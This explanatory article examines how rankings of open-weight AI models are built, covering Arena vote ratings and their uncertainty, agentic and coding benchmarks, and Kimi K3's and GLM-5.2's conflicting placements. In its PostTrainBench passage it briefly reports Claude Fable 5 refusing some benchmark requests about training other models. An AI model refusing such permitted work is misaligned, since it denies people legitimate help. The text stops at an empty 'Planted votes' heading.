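# Do rankings of open-weight AI models reflect real capability? Arena votes, agentic benchmarks and coding tests

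## What are open-weight models ranked on?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most public rankings of such models cover large language models, which write text and computer code in response to requests. The rankings draw on three main kinds of evidence: votes by users who compare two answers, tests in which a model operates a computer to reach a goal, and tests in which it fixes real software. Open-weight models now top some lists but rank far down others. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took first place in a ranking for website code in July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*.

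### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's predictions fit the training material. These numbers are called weights, which *Vision on AI Openness* (G7 technology ministers, 2026) defines as the "learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Few people own hardware that can run a model of that size, so many users of the largest open-weight models rent access from companies that host them.

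The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users reach the model through a product made by the developer or a partner, or through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Outsiders can test the model's answers but cannot run the model themselves.

A fully open-source model is released with more than its weights. Ai2, an American research institute, also publishes the training data and training code of its OLMo 2 models, so that other researchers can see how the models were made. Most open-weight developers do not publish these. Journalists and companies still often call open-weight models "open source", and the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights.

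The G7 ministers reserve the label "Open Weights" for models under a licence without restrictions on use, and put models with commercial or geographical limits in a lower tier, "Weights Available". Kimi K3 would fall in the lower tier because, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell the model as a cloud service. "Open-weight" covers both tiers below, since the licence doesn't matter for judging performance. The missing training data is a problem for judging performance, because nobody outside the company can search it for a test's questions and answers.

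Many Chinese models are open-weight, but not all. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. However, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* described a run of closed releases in spring 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo. Alibaba had kept its best models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. On 13 August 2026, it released the weights of a flagship model in its top "Max" tier for the first time, Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI with GPT-OSS in August 2025 and Meta with Muse Glimmer a year later. A chart of American against Chinese models from early 2026 may therefore have closed models on both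 sides, so it does not show how closed models compare with open-weight ones.

### Who relies on the rankings

Buyers have money at stake in these rankings. MIT Sloan describes a study in which the researchers Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers can reach many models. Over five months, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and open ones 23 cents, yet closed models kept close to 80% of the usage. Whether closed models were worth the higher price depends on how much better they are. Nagle and Yue measured quality with scores from two public sources, the comparison site Artificial Analysis and the voting site Arena. If those scores favour one group of models, any conclusion about value for money will favour that group too.

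Model developers use the same scores during development, submitting unreleased versions to Arena under codenames. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to companies and model laboratories, according to its *FAQ*.

Governments also rely on rankings. The OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, tracks the progress of open-weight models with a quality index. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, the index for text models averages Arena ratings with scores on MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice exams. The finding that open-weight quality has risen quickly since early 2024 therefore depends partly on users' votes. Officials have little settled guidance on how to interpret such numbers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests "are only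 beginning to emerge".

### A vote between two answers

An arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote. On the best-known site, called Arena, a user might ask for a web page with a booking form for a small hotel. Two unnamed models each produce a page, and the user picks the better one. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the site shows which models made the pages only after the user votes. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, and neither do votes in a separate mode where users choose the models themselves.

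The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system in chess, converts the arena votes into one rating for each AI model. The gap between two ratings predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other.

Arena has no answer key for checking responses. A hotel's booking form might lose every second booking, and unless the user tests it thoroughly, they will vote for whichever page looks better. However, the requests come from people who want something, and they cover matters that no answer key could settle, such as the tone of a letter.

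### A goal in a terminal

An agentic benchmark gives a model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Terminal-Bench, one of the most widely used, has 89 tasks that a model must carry out in a terminal, a window for typing text commands. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, mentions tasks such as building the program CompCert from its source code and installing Windows 3.11, an operating system from the early 1990s. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists others, including modernising a program written in COBOL, an old business language (rated easy), and fixing the memory management of the OCaml programming language (rated hard).

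The model starts with a written instruction and a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files. It might list the installed packages, start the build, read an error message, add a missing library and try again. Once the model decides the job is finished, a verifier, the automatic grader, runs test scripts in the same container. These scripts are hidden from the model while it works. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a partial solution gets no credit.

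A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness passes it the instruction, runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model with access to tools and the harness as the system that supplies them. Terminal-Bench has its own harness, Terminus-2, and companies sell others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every Terminal-Bench score is for a model and a harness together.

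The usual score is the pass rate, the fraction of tasks solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that its starting agent solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 58.33%. One more success would have added almost three percentage points, so the score is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

Scores also depend on how many times the agent attempts each task. *Occamy-1.0* reports one run per task, while *KISS Sorcar* reports five runs for most tasks and counts as failures nine tasks that were skipped because the model had never completed them before. Some reports instead use "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For any k above one, this is at least as high as the ordinary pass rate, and it overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell which attempts succeeded.

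### A bug in a repository

In a software-engineering benchmark, a model must change a real repository, the collection of files that makes up a program. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these benchmarks with *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each human fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. A model receives the issue and the old code, and its edit must pass those tests as well as others that check whether existing features still work.

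One task comes from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation for software. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section named "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that the researchers had adapted from the open-weight CodeLlama, changed the right function, but as though the setting were always on. A hidden test produced documentation with the setting off, and the result didn't match the expected text. The advantage of grading by running code is that it can catch mistakes like this one, which a person skimming the edit could easily have missed.

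In the original experiments, models mostly saw a selection of files and wrote one edit. Today they usually work as agents. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes running a 500-task subset that software developers had checked by hand, minus 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. The model can search the repository, edit files and run commands in a simple loop. Its token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in one attempt, is two million tokens, plus a larger allowance for text already stored from earlier steps. A model that exceeds the limit must submit its work so far. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the repository's later history because it contains the human solution.

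### Real capability, and how a ranking can miss it

People tend to read the resulting numbers as levels of ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers, too, often report benchmark results as if these were the same as general capability. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it should measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

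For choosing a model, real capability means performance on unseen tasks of the kind the user cares about, under the conditions of actual use. The tasks must be unseen so that models get no credit for remembered answers. No single ranking is correct for every user, because a bank with old COBOL programs and a studio that designs web pages could rank the same models differently and both be right. The conditions of use include the harness, the hosting company, and the time and money available for each task. A ranking can fail to reflect real capability if it measures something else, measures with error, or tests a different model or setup from the one people use.

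An arena measures what its visitors prefer, which is useful to someone building a chat service for similar visitors but may not help someone who needs correct tax advice. Test suites can also miss what users need. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' ordinary work, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on routine jobs. Jimenez and colleagues conceded that code can pass its tests and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by a person. Collecting more votes or adding more tasks of the same sort does not fix these problems.

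Even a benchmark that tests the right skills can contain faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, query-optimize, the verifier required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned. On five tasks, agents passed at most 15% of the time before repairs, which centred on the verifier, and more than half the time afterwards. The repairs helped stronger agents more, because most of the defective tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solved anyway. The overall order of the 19 agents tested stayed much the same, but individual agents moved by up to three places.

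The setup can matter as much as the marking. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2 under the standard time limit, and most of that gap closed when the agents had much longer to work. Either figure is therefore of limited use to a buyer who plans to use a third harness. With open-weight models, it may also be unclear which model earned the score. Kimi K3 reached its place in the coding arena on 16 July 2026, when it was available only through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect the model or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

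## Where do rankings of the same open-weight model disagree?

In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's board for website code, second on a test of office work, third on a broad index of benchmarks, ninth on Arena's general chat board and tenth on another Arena board for programming. The table below also includes a much weaker result in mathematics and later results from two of the Arena boards, up to late November.

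The Arena website-code scores of 16 July come from Notebookcheck, and the other Arena figures come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly reprint of Arena's results. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the tests in its index itself, and the office-work scores come from its *Kimi K3* (2026). The mathematics result is from Epoch AI, as reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The last column names the leader, or the runner-up where Kimi K3 led.

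| Measure | Date (2026) | Kimi K3's score | Rank | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, frontend | 16 July | 1,679 | 1st | Claude Fable 5: 1,631 |
| Arena, frontend | 27 July–2 August | 1,676 | 2nd | Claude Opus 5: 1,705 |
| Arena, frontend | 16–22 November | 1,659 | 22nd | Claude Fable 5.2: 1,824 |
| Arena, text | 13–19 July | 1,486 | 9th | Claude Fable 5: 1,507 |
| Arena, text | 27 July–2 August | 1,485 | 13th | Claude Fable 5: 1,509 |
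| Arena, text | 16–22 November | 1,488 | 22nd | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 |
| Arena, code | 13–19 July | 1,529 | 10th | Claude Opus 4.7: 1,553 |
| Intelligence Index | 17 July | 57 | 3rd | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both ahead |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 21 July | 1,543 | 2nd | Claude Fable 5: 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July | about 39% | well behind the leaders | Some OpenAI and Anthropic models: near 90% |

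The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and the Gemini models from Google. All of them are closed.

### Three boards on one site

Arena's frontend board covers web pages, its code board covers programming questions in chat, and its text board covers chat of every kind. Because the frontend and code boards test different kinds of programming, Kimi K3 ranked first on one and tenth on the other in the same week.

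Chance could explain part of this difference. Kimi K3 had only 798 votes on the code board, according to IT之家, and a margin of error of 22 points either way. It trailed the leader by 24 points.

Ranks also make the results look further apart than they were. Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points on Arena's frontend board and trailed it by 21 on the text board. On Arena's scale, this means that users should prefer Kimi K3's page in about 57% of votes and its answer in about 47%. The two models were fairly close on both boards, although Kimi K3 came first on the frontend board and ninth on the text board, where eight models fitted into the small gap above it.

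Kimi K3's frontend lead depended partly on which votes Arena counted for the runner-up, Claude Fable 5. Arena (2026) rated Fable 5 at 1,654 on 19 June. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site recalculated that model's scores on several boards, including the one for code, on 12 July from votes cast since 1 July. Its frontend rating on 16 July was 1,631, 48 points behind Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would still have come first against the June rating, but by 25 points.

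### A broad index and a hard mathematics test

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one score. Kimi K3 scored 57, which Artificial Analysis judged to be level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The next open-weight models were GLM-5.2 (51) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (44).

Artificial Analysis also published results for individual tests, and Kimi K3's varied a lot. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether an agent can carry out workflows in business software. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer, rose from 39% to 51%. A single index number doesn't show that increase, which matters to anyone who needs a model for looking up facts.

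Scores from two versions of the same test can also differ greatly. Kimi K3 scored 53% on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, reports 30.8% on the benchmark's 600 public tasks. The model came first both times, but the two scores give very different impressions of how reliable it is.

The result in mathematics is harder to reconcile with the others. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A model can write and run short Python programs before submitting a final answer. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the Tier 4 problems, less than half the share the best closed models solved. Mistakes in the test are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the organisation corrected 12 Tier 4 problems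 and removed seven others on 12 June, a month before Kimi K3 came out.

Arena's text board could easily fail to show a weakness of this kind, because few people ask research-level mathematics questions on a chat site, and even fewer could tell which of two answers was right. An easier exam can also fail to show it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Moonshot AI reported 93.5% for Kimi K3 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest score among the six models it compared. When every strong model answers more than 90% of the questions correctly, there is little room for their scores to differ.

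### A steady rating and a falling rank

Kimi K3's text rating rose only two points between mid-July and November, but its rank fell 13 places. It was ninth in mid-July with 1,486 points and 13th at the start of August with 1,485. In mid-October it was 16th with 1,488, according to 杨's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). IT之家 reported it in 20th place with 1,487 in the second week of November and in 22nd with 1,488 a week later.

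On the frontend board, Kimi K3 lost 20 points and 21 places between 16 July and late November. In that time, Arena added newer models that ranked above it: Claude Opus 5 on 27 July, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. By late November, the top ten were all newer than Kimi K3.

A rank shows how many models are rated higher, which matters to someone choosing a model today, but it's a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. A company that started using Kimi K3 in July and was happy with the web pages it produced had little reason to worry about its fall to 22nd, though the company did have more alternatives to consider.

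A model can also have the same rank on two boards but trail the leader by very different margins. In late November, Kimi K3 was 22nd on both the text and frontend boards. It was 39 points behind the leader in text, which corresponds to winning about 44% of votes against that model, and 165 points behind in frontend work, which corresponds to about 28%. Since mid-July, the highest rating had risen by 145 points on the frontend board but only 20 on the text board.

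In IT之家's November figures, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 24 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the frontend board but six points behind it on the text board. The frontend gap is larger than the margins of error can explain, while the text gap is within them.

Benchmark scores can also change over time when the model stays the same. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Kimi K3 (Max)*, gives Kimi K3 an Intelligence Index score of 44 instead of 57. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, and on 6 August it upgraded the models that grade some of the answers. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the lower one is not evidence that Kimi K3 got worse.

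### GLM-5.2 on two voting sites

A month before Kimi K3 appeared, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 took first place on Design Arena, a separate site that also uses blind votes. Gizmochina (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 led the board for web pages made in a single round without an agent, scoring about 1,360. It had overtaken Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Claude Opus.

GLM-5.2 did not lead Design Arena's other boards. It ranked second to Claude Fable 5 in game development, data visualisation and 3D design, and fourth in user-interface components, according to the site's own account, *How GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 At Website Design*.

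GLM-5.2 ranked first for web design on Design Arena, but Arena's frontend board put Claude Fable 5 ahead of it. On 19 June, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,654 and GLM-5.2 at 1,593, which means that GLM-5.2 should win about 41% of votes between them. The tasks may explain the reversal, since Arena's board includes work in which a model uses tools over many steps, while the Design Arena board covered pages made in one go. The two sites may also attract different voters.

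GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 can also swap places on tests that don't use votes. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve other language models through further training. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news article about GLM-5.2, reported 34.3% for GLM-5.2 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. A few weeks later, Moonshot AI published the same 34.3% for GLM-5.2 but 41.4% for Claude Fable 5. In Moonshot's runs, Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever Claude Fable 5 refused a request because of its usage policy. This may explain some of the difference, and it means the 41.4% is a combined score for the two Claude models.

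### How far benchmarks agree in general

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 attracted attention partly because their results were so uneven, so rankings may disagree about them more than about most models. Researchers have studied the question more broadly by putting many models' scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. If the first sum, or component, accounts for most of the variation, the benchmarks mostly put models in a similar order.

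*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to dozens of models and a set of common benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) applied related methods from intelligence research to 591 models and 12 tests. It also found a general factor, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

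These samples included both weak and strong models, which makes agreement look high because almost any test can distinguish a tiny model from a very large one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes a related criticism, that the "capabilities" such methods extract often measure little more than a model's size.

Burnham (2025) looked at more recent models for Epoch AI in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component was again a general one. The second separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Burnham jokingly called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored high on it. Kimi K3's July results were strong in office work and weak in hard mathematics, which roughly fits this pattern.

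With Kimi K3, Moonshot AI published scores for six models on eight coding tests. The tests agree much less on the order of the top three models, which are close together, than on the order of all six. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across all 28 pairs of tests, the average correlation is 0.63 for the six models and −0.09 for the three with the best average rank (Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Each of these three came first on at least two of the tests.

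Moonshot chose the eight tests, which are a small sample and include one of its own. It also ran Kimi K3 in its own harness on most of them and took many competitors' scores from other sources, so differences in setup probably cause some of the disagreement. Still, we would expect this contrast if a shared general ability determines the broad order, while specific skills, setup and chance decide the top places.

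Moonshot's figures include 19 tests in coding, agentic work and science on which both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have a score. Kimi K3 did better on all 19, and it also had a higher rating than GLM-5.2 on Arena's frontend and text boards. Against Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 did better on only seven of the 19 tests, one of them by a tenth of a point.

Someone choosing between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on quality alone could therefore have used almost any of these rankings and reached the same answer. Between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, the answer depended on the test. For a choice that close, using the few tests most like the intended work, or trying both models on a sample of it, would help a buyer more than counting first places. The choice between closed models can also depend on the test. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's frontend board overall, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in the category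 for pages that follow a reference design (Arena, 2026).

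## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking, and how firm is the order?

An arena ranks models using a formula that finds the ratings most consistent with all the votes. Arena's text board had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but many models near the top have ratings so close that their exact order means very little.

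### From a prompt to a counted vote

An Arena user compares answers from two unnamed models and can choose either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. After each vote, Arena draws two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draw favours pairs with similar ratings, because those are the hardest to rank against each other.

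Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. It limits how many votes it counts on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to its changelog. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes). Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from sessions in which users chat with a single model of their choice. It turns a tenth of these sessions into anonymous contests between two random models. In these contests, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its formula that estimate and remove both effects, much as it already did for the length and formatting of answers. Its separate ranking of agents uses no votes.

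### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model uses this formula to turn two ratings, R_A and R_B, into the chance that a user prefers model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Kimi K3's 48-point frontend lead over Claude Fable 5 in July corresponds to about 57% of votes, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57. The same formula gives 72% for Claude Fable 5.2's 165-point lead over Kimi K3 in late November, and 91% for a 400-point lead.

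Arena's software works backwards from votes to ratings. It looks for the ratings that would have made the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the simplest version, each model's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. If the formula gives a model 500 expected wins in 1,000 votes and it has won 570, its rating has to rise. An extra win over a strong model raises a rating more than an extra win over a weak one, because the win over the weak model was already likely.

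The formula has no place for ties, so Arena treats each tie as half a win for both models. A predicted 57% is therefore a model's share of wins plus half its share of ties. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 35% of older Arena votes between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a model with a 48-point lead would win 39.5% of votes outright, lose 25.5% and tie the rest, so most users would not have chosen its answer.

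Ratings are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so Arena has to fix the scale by hand. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena did so by setting an older open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. Each board has its own scale, so Kimi K3's 1,659 on the frontend board and 1,488 on the text board do not mean that it is better at web pages than at chat. A high rating also does not show that a model's answers are good, because if every model gave bad tax advice, the least bad would still come first.

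### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

A different set of votes would have produced slightly different ratings, so Arena publishes a confidence interval around each rating to show how large this chance variation could be. The ranking software that LMArena (Arena's former name) released publicly calculates 95% intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected new votes from the same kinds of users and prompts, and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the rating that unlimited votes would give. The intervals don't account for the possibility that other kinds of users or prompts would favour different models.

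The models in seventh to 10th place on the November text board show why this matters. The table uses the ratings, margins and vote counts that IT之家 published for the week to 22 November.

| Place | Model | Rating | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 | 1,494–1,512 | 5,216 |
| 8th | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 1,500–1,506 | 84,188 |
| 9th | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 | 1,498–1,508 | 22,408 |
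| 10th | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 1,497–1,505 | 64,074 |

Only two points separate the four models, and a model with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3% of votes. All four intervals overlap, so the votes are no good reason to prefer the seventh model to the 10th. Arena's own page for the same date lists Claude Opus 4.6 seventh and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, with ratings within a point of IT之家's.

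More votes narrow an interval, but slowly, and halving the margin of error generally takes about four times as many. Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 times as many votes as Claude Fable 5.2, and its interval was a third as wide.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could hold given all the models' intervals. To find a model's best possible place, Arena counts the models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval and adds one. Only Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon lie wholly above Claude Fable 5.2, so its best place is third. To find the worst place, Arena counts every model whose interval reaches above the bottom of that model's interval. Claude Fable 5.2's worst place is therefore 14th or lower, which makes its listed rank of seventh imprecise.

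First place was also uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points, but the margins of error were 10 points for Carbon and five for Argon. On software and IT prompts, Carbon led by only one point, according to Arena (2026).

The leading Chinese models were just as hard to separate, because all four of their intervals overlap. Kimi K3 ranked 22nd with 1,488 points, Qwen 3.8 Max ranked 26th with 1,484, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 ranked 29th and 30th with 1,482 each. But Kimi K3 trailed the top-ranked model by 39 points, far more than the two models' margins of error.

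Checking for overlap is a cautious test, because two models can differ by more than chance even if their intervals overlap a little. Gemini 4 Carbon was 14 points ahead of the third-placed model, Gemini 4 Neon. Their margins of error were 10 and nine points, so their intervals overlapped by five points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 10² + 9², or about 13.5 points, slightly less than the 14-point lead.

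New models have the widest intervals because they have the fewest votes. Research described in a University of Michigan (2025) article found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. The researchers got more consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to votes from rare pairings, which corrects some of the imbalance but widens the intervals. A year later, it introduced AutoEval, which provides provisional scores for models that don't yet have enough human votes.

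### One rating for every opponent

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B by odds of two to one, and B beats C by three to one, then A must beat C by six to one. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule. Bakshi and colleagues tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair of models, they compared the direct results with those implied by the pair's results against shared opponents.

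For unrelated models, the direct results matched the formula's predictions almost perfectly. For related models, they were more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. This is probably because related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so votes between them depend on the few details in which one is better, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste.

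Bakshi and colleagues express the effect as a multiplier on the rating gap. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from one company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave weaker estimates in the same direction. Related models also tied more often, with pairs of versions and pairs of sizes tying in 43% to 44% of votes.

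This matters most to someone deciding whether to upgrade. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 24-point frontend lead over Kimi K3 in November implies that it wins 53% of votes between them. If the multiplier of 1.37 applies to these two models, the true figure is nearer 55%. The error is small for models this close but grows with a wider gap, where a predicted 70% would become 76%. Correcting for family resemblance barely changed the overall order of models, so the resemblance affects predictions for particular pairs more than it affects the ranking.

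A more serious failure would be a cycle, in which users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking could then order all three correctly. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than models that do not, so cycles do not seem to be a major problem in Arena's data.

### Who votes, and on what

A single rating also averages over everyone who votes. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and argued that the average hides groups with conflicting preferences. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. When the researchers ranked the models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved an average of five to 14 places.

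Some of this movement is probably chance. The study ranked groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to order 52 models reliably. But ratings spread out more when the researchers grouped votes by language than when they grouped them at random, which suggests that part of the language effect is real.

Moondra and colleagues also report that most votes cancel against opposing votes on the same pair of models, giving the share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. These figures are weaker evidence of conflict between groups, because close contests produce the same result even if all users have similar tastes. When one model beats another by 57 votes to 43, 43 votes on each side cancel, which is 86% of the total.

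The researchers also found that a set of five rankings could predict 96% of votes well, while the overall ranking met the same standard for only 21%. This test is generous because a vote counted if any one of the five rankings predicted it well. Even a ranking and its exact reverse would together predict most votes well if the rating gaps were large.

Arena says little about its voters. Its FAQ describes a global community ranging from "AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers, and everyday users", but gives no numbers for age, country or occupation. The data that Moondra and colleagues studied did not identify voters, so one person could have cast many of the votes. Without details about who voted, outsiders cannot adjust the ratings to match a particular population, as pollsters do with surveys.

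About 3.1 million of the text board's 9.2 million votes in November were on software and IT, so the general chat rating partly measures programming help. Arena classed 5.5% of prompts as expert-level when it introduced that category in November 2025. Votes from converted chats have since changed the mix, because their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. A company that wants a model for customer letters would do better to look at the writing category than the overall list.

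Researchers can check Arena's calculations. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, along with the models' names. The current FAQ mentions only "a portion" of the voting data.

The intervals also depend on votes being independent, which repeat voters could undermine. Two hundred votes from one person with unusual tastes carry less information than 200 votes from different people. Bakshi and colleagues found that results for pairs of models varied more than independent votes should, with variance 1.71 times the expected level in the older data and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. Simple intervals would need to be about 31% wider for the older votes and 6% wider for the newer ones to account for this. Repeat voting is only one possible cause, since the variance also rises if the formula fits some pairs badly.

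### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used 57,477 human votes from Arena, cast when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. They estimated how far each vote moved the gap between two leading models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings.

Removing two votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both votes, users had preferred much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, to GPT-4-1106-preview. The formula predicts that a leading model will win nearly all such contests, so an upset lowers its rating more than a loss to a close rival does. On an Arena board for websites, the researchers had to remove 18 of 10,501 votes to change the leader.

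These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes that mattered most. When they removed 1% of the 57,477 votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other set of votes they tested, including the one for websites, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. When confidence intervals were taken into account, they had to remove 29 votes, instead of two, to change which models shared first place.

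The finding mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were almost level, as their overlapping intervals also indicated. It does not show that a handful of votes could reverse a large gap. Today, a few upsets could probably overturn Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead on the text board, which rests on 4,262 votes for that model, but they probably could not overturn Claude Fable 5.2's 165-point lead over Kimi K3 in frontend work.

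The firmest ranking in the study came from MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the leader. They suggest the ranking was firmer because the questions were carefully prepared and the judges were experts. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so the leader may have had fewer close rivals.

### Planted votes

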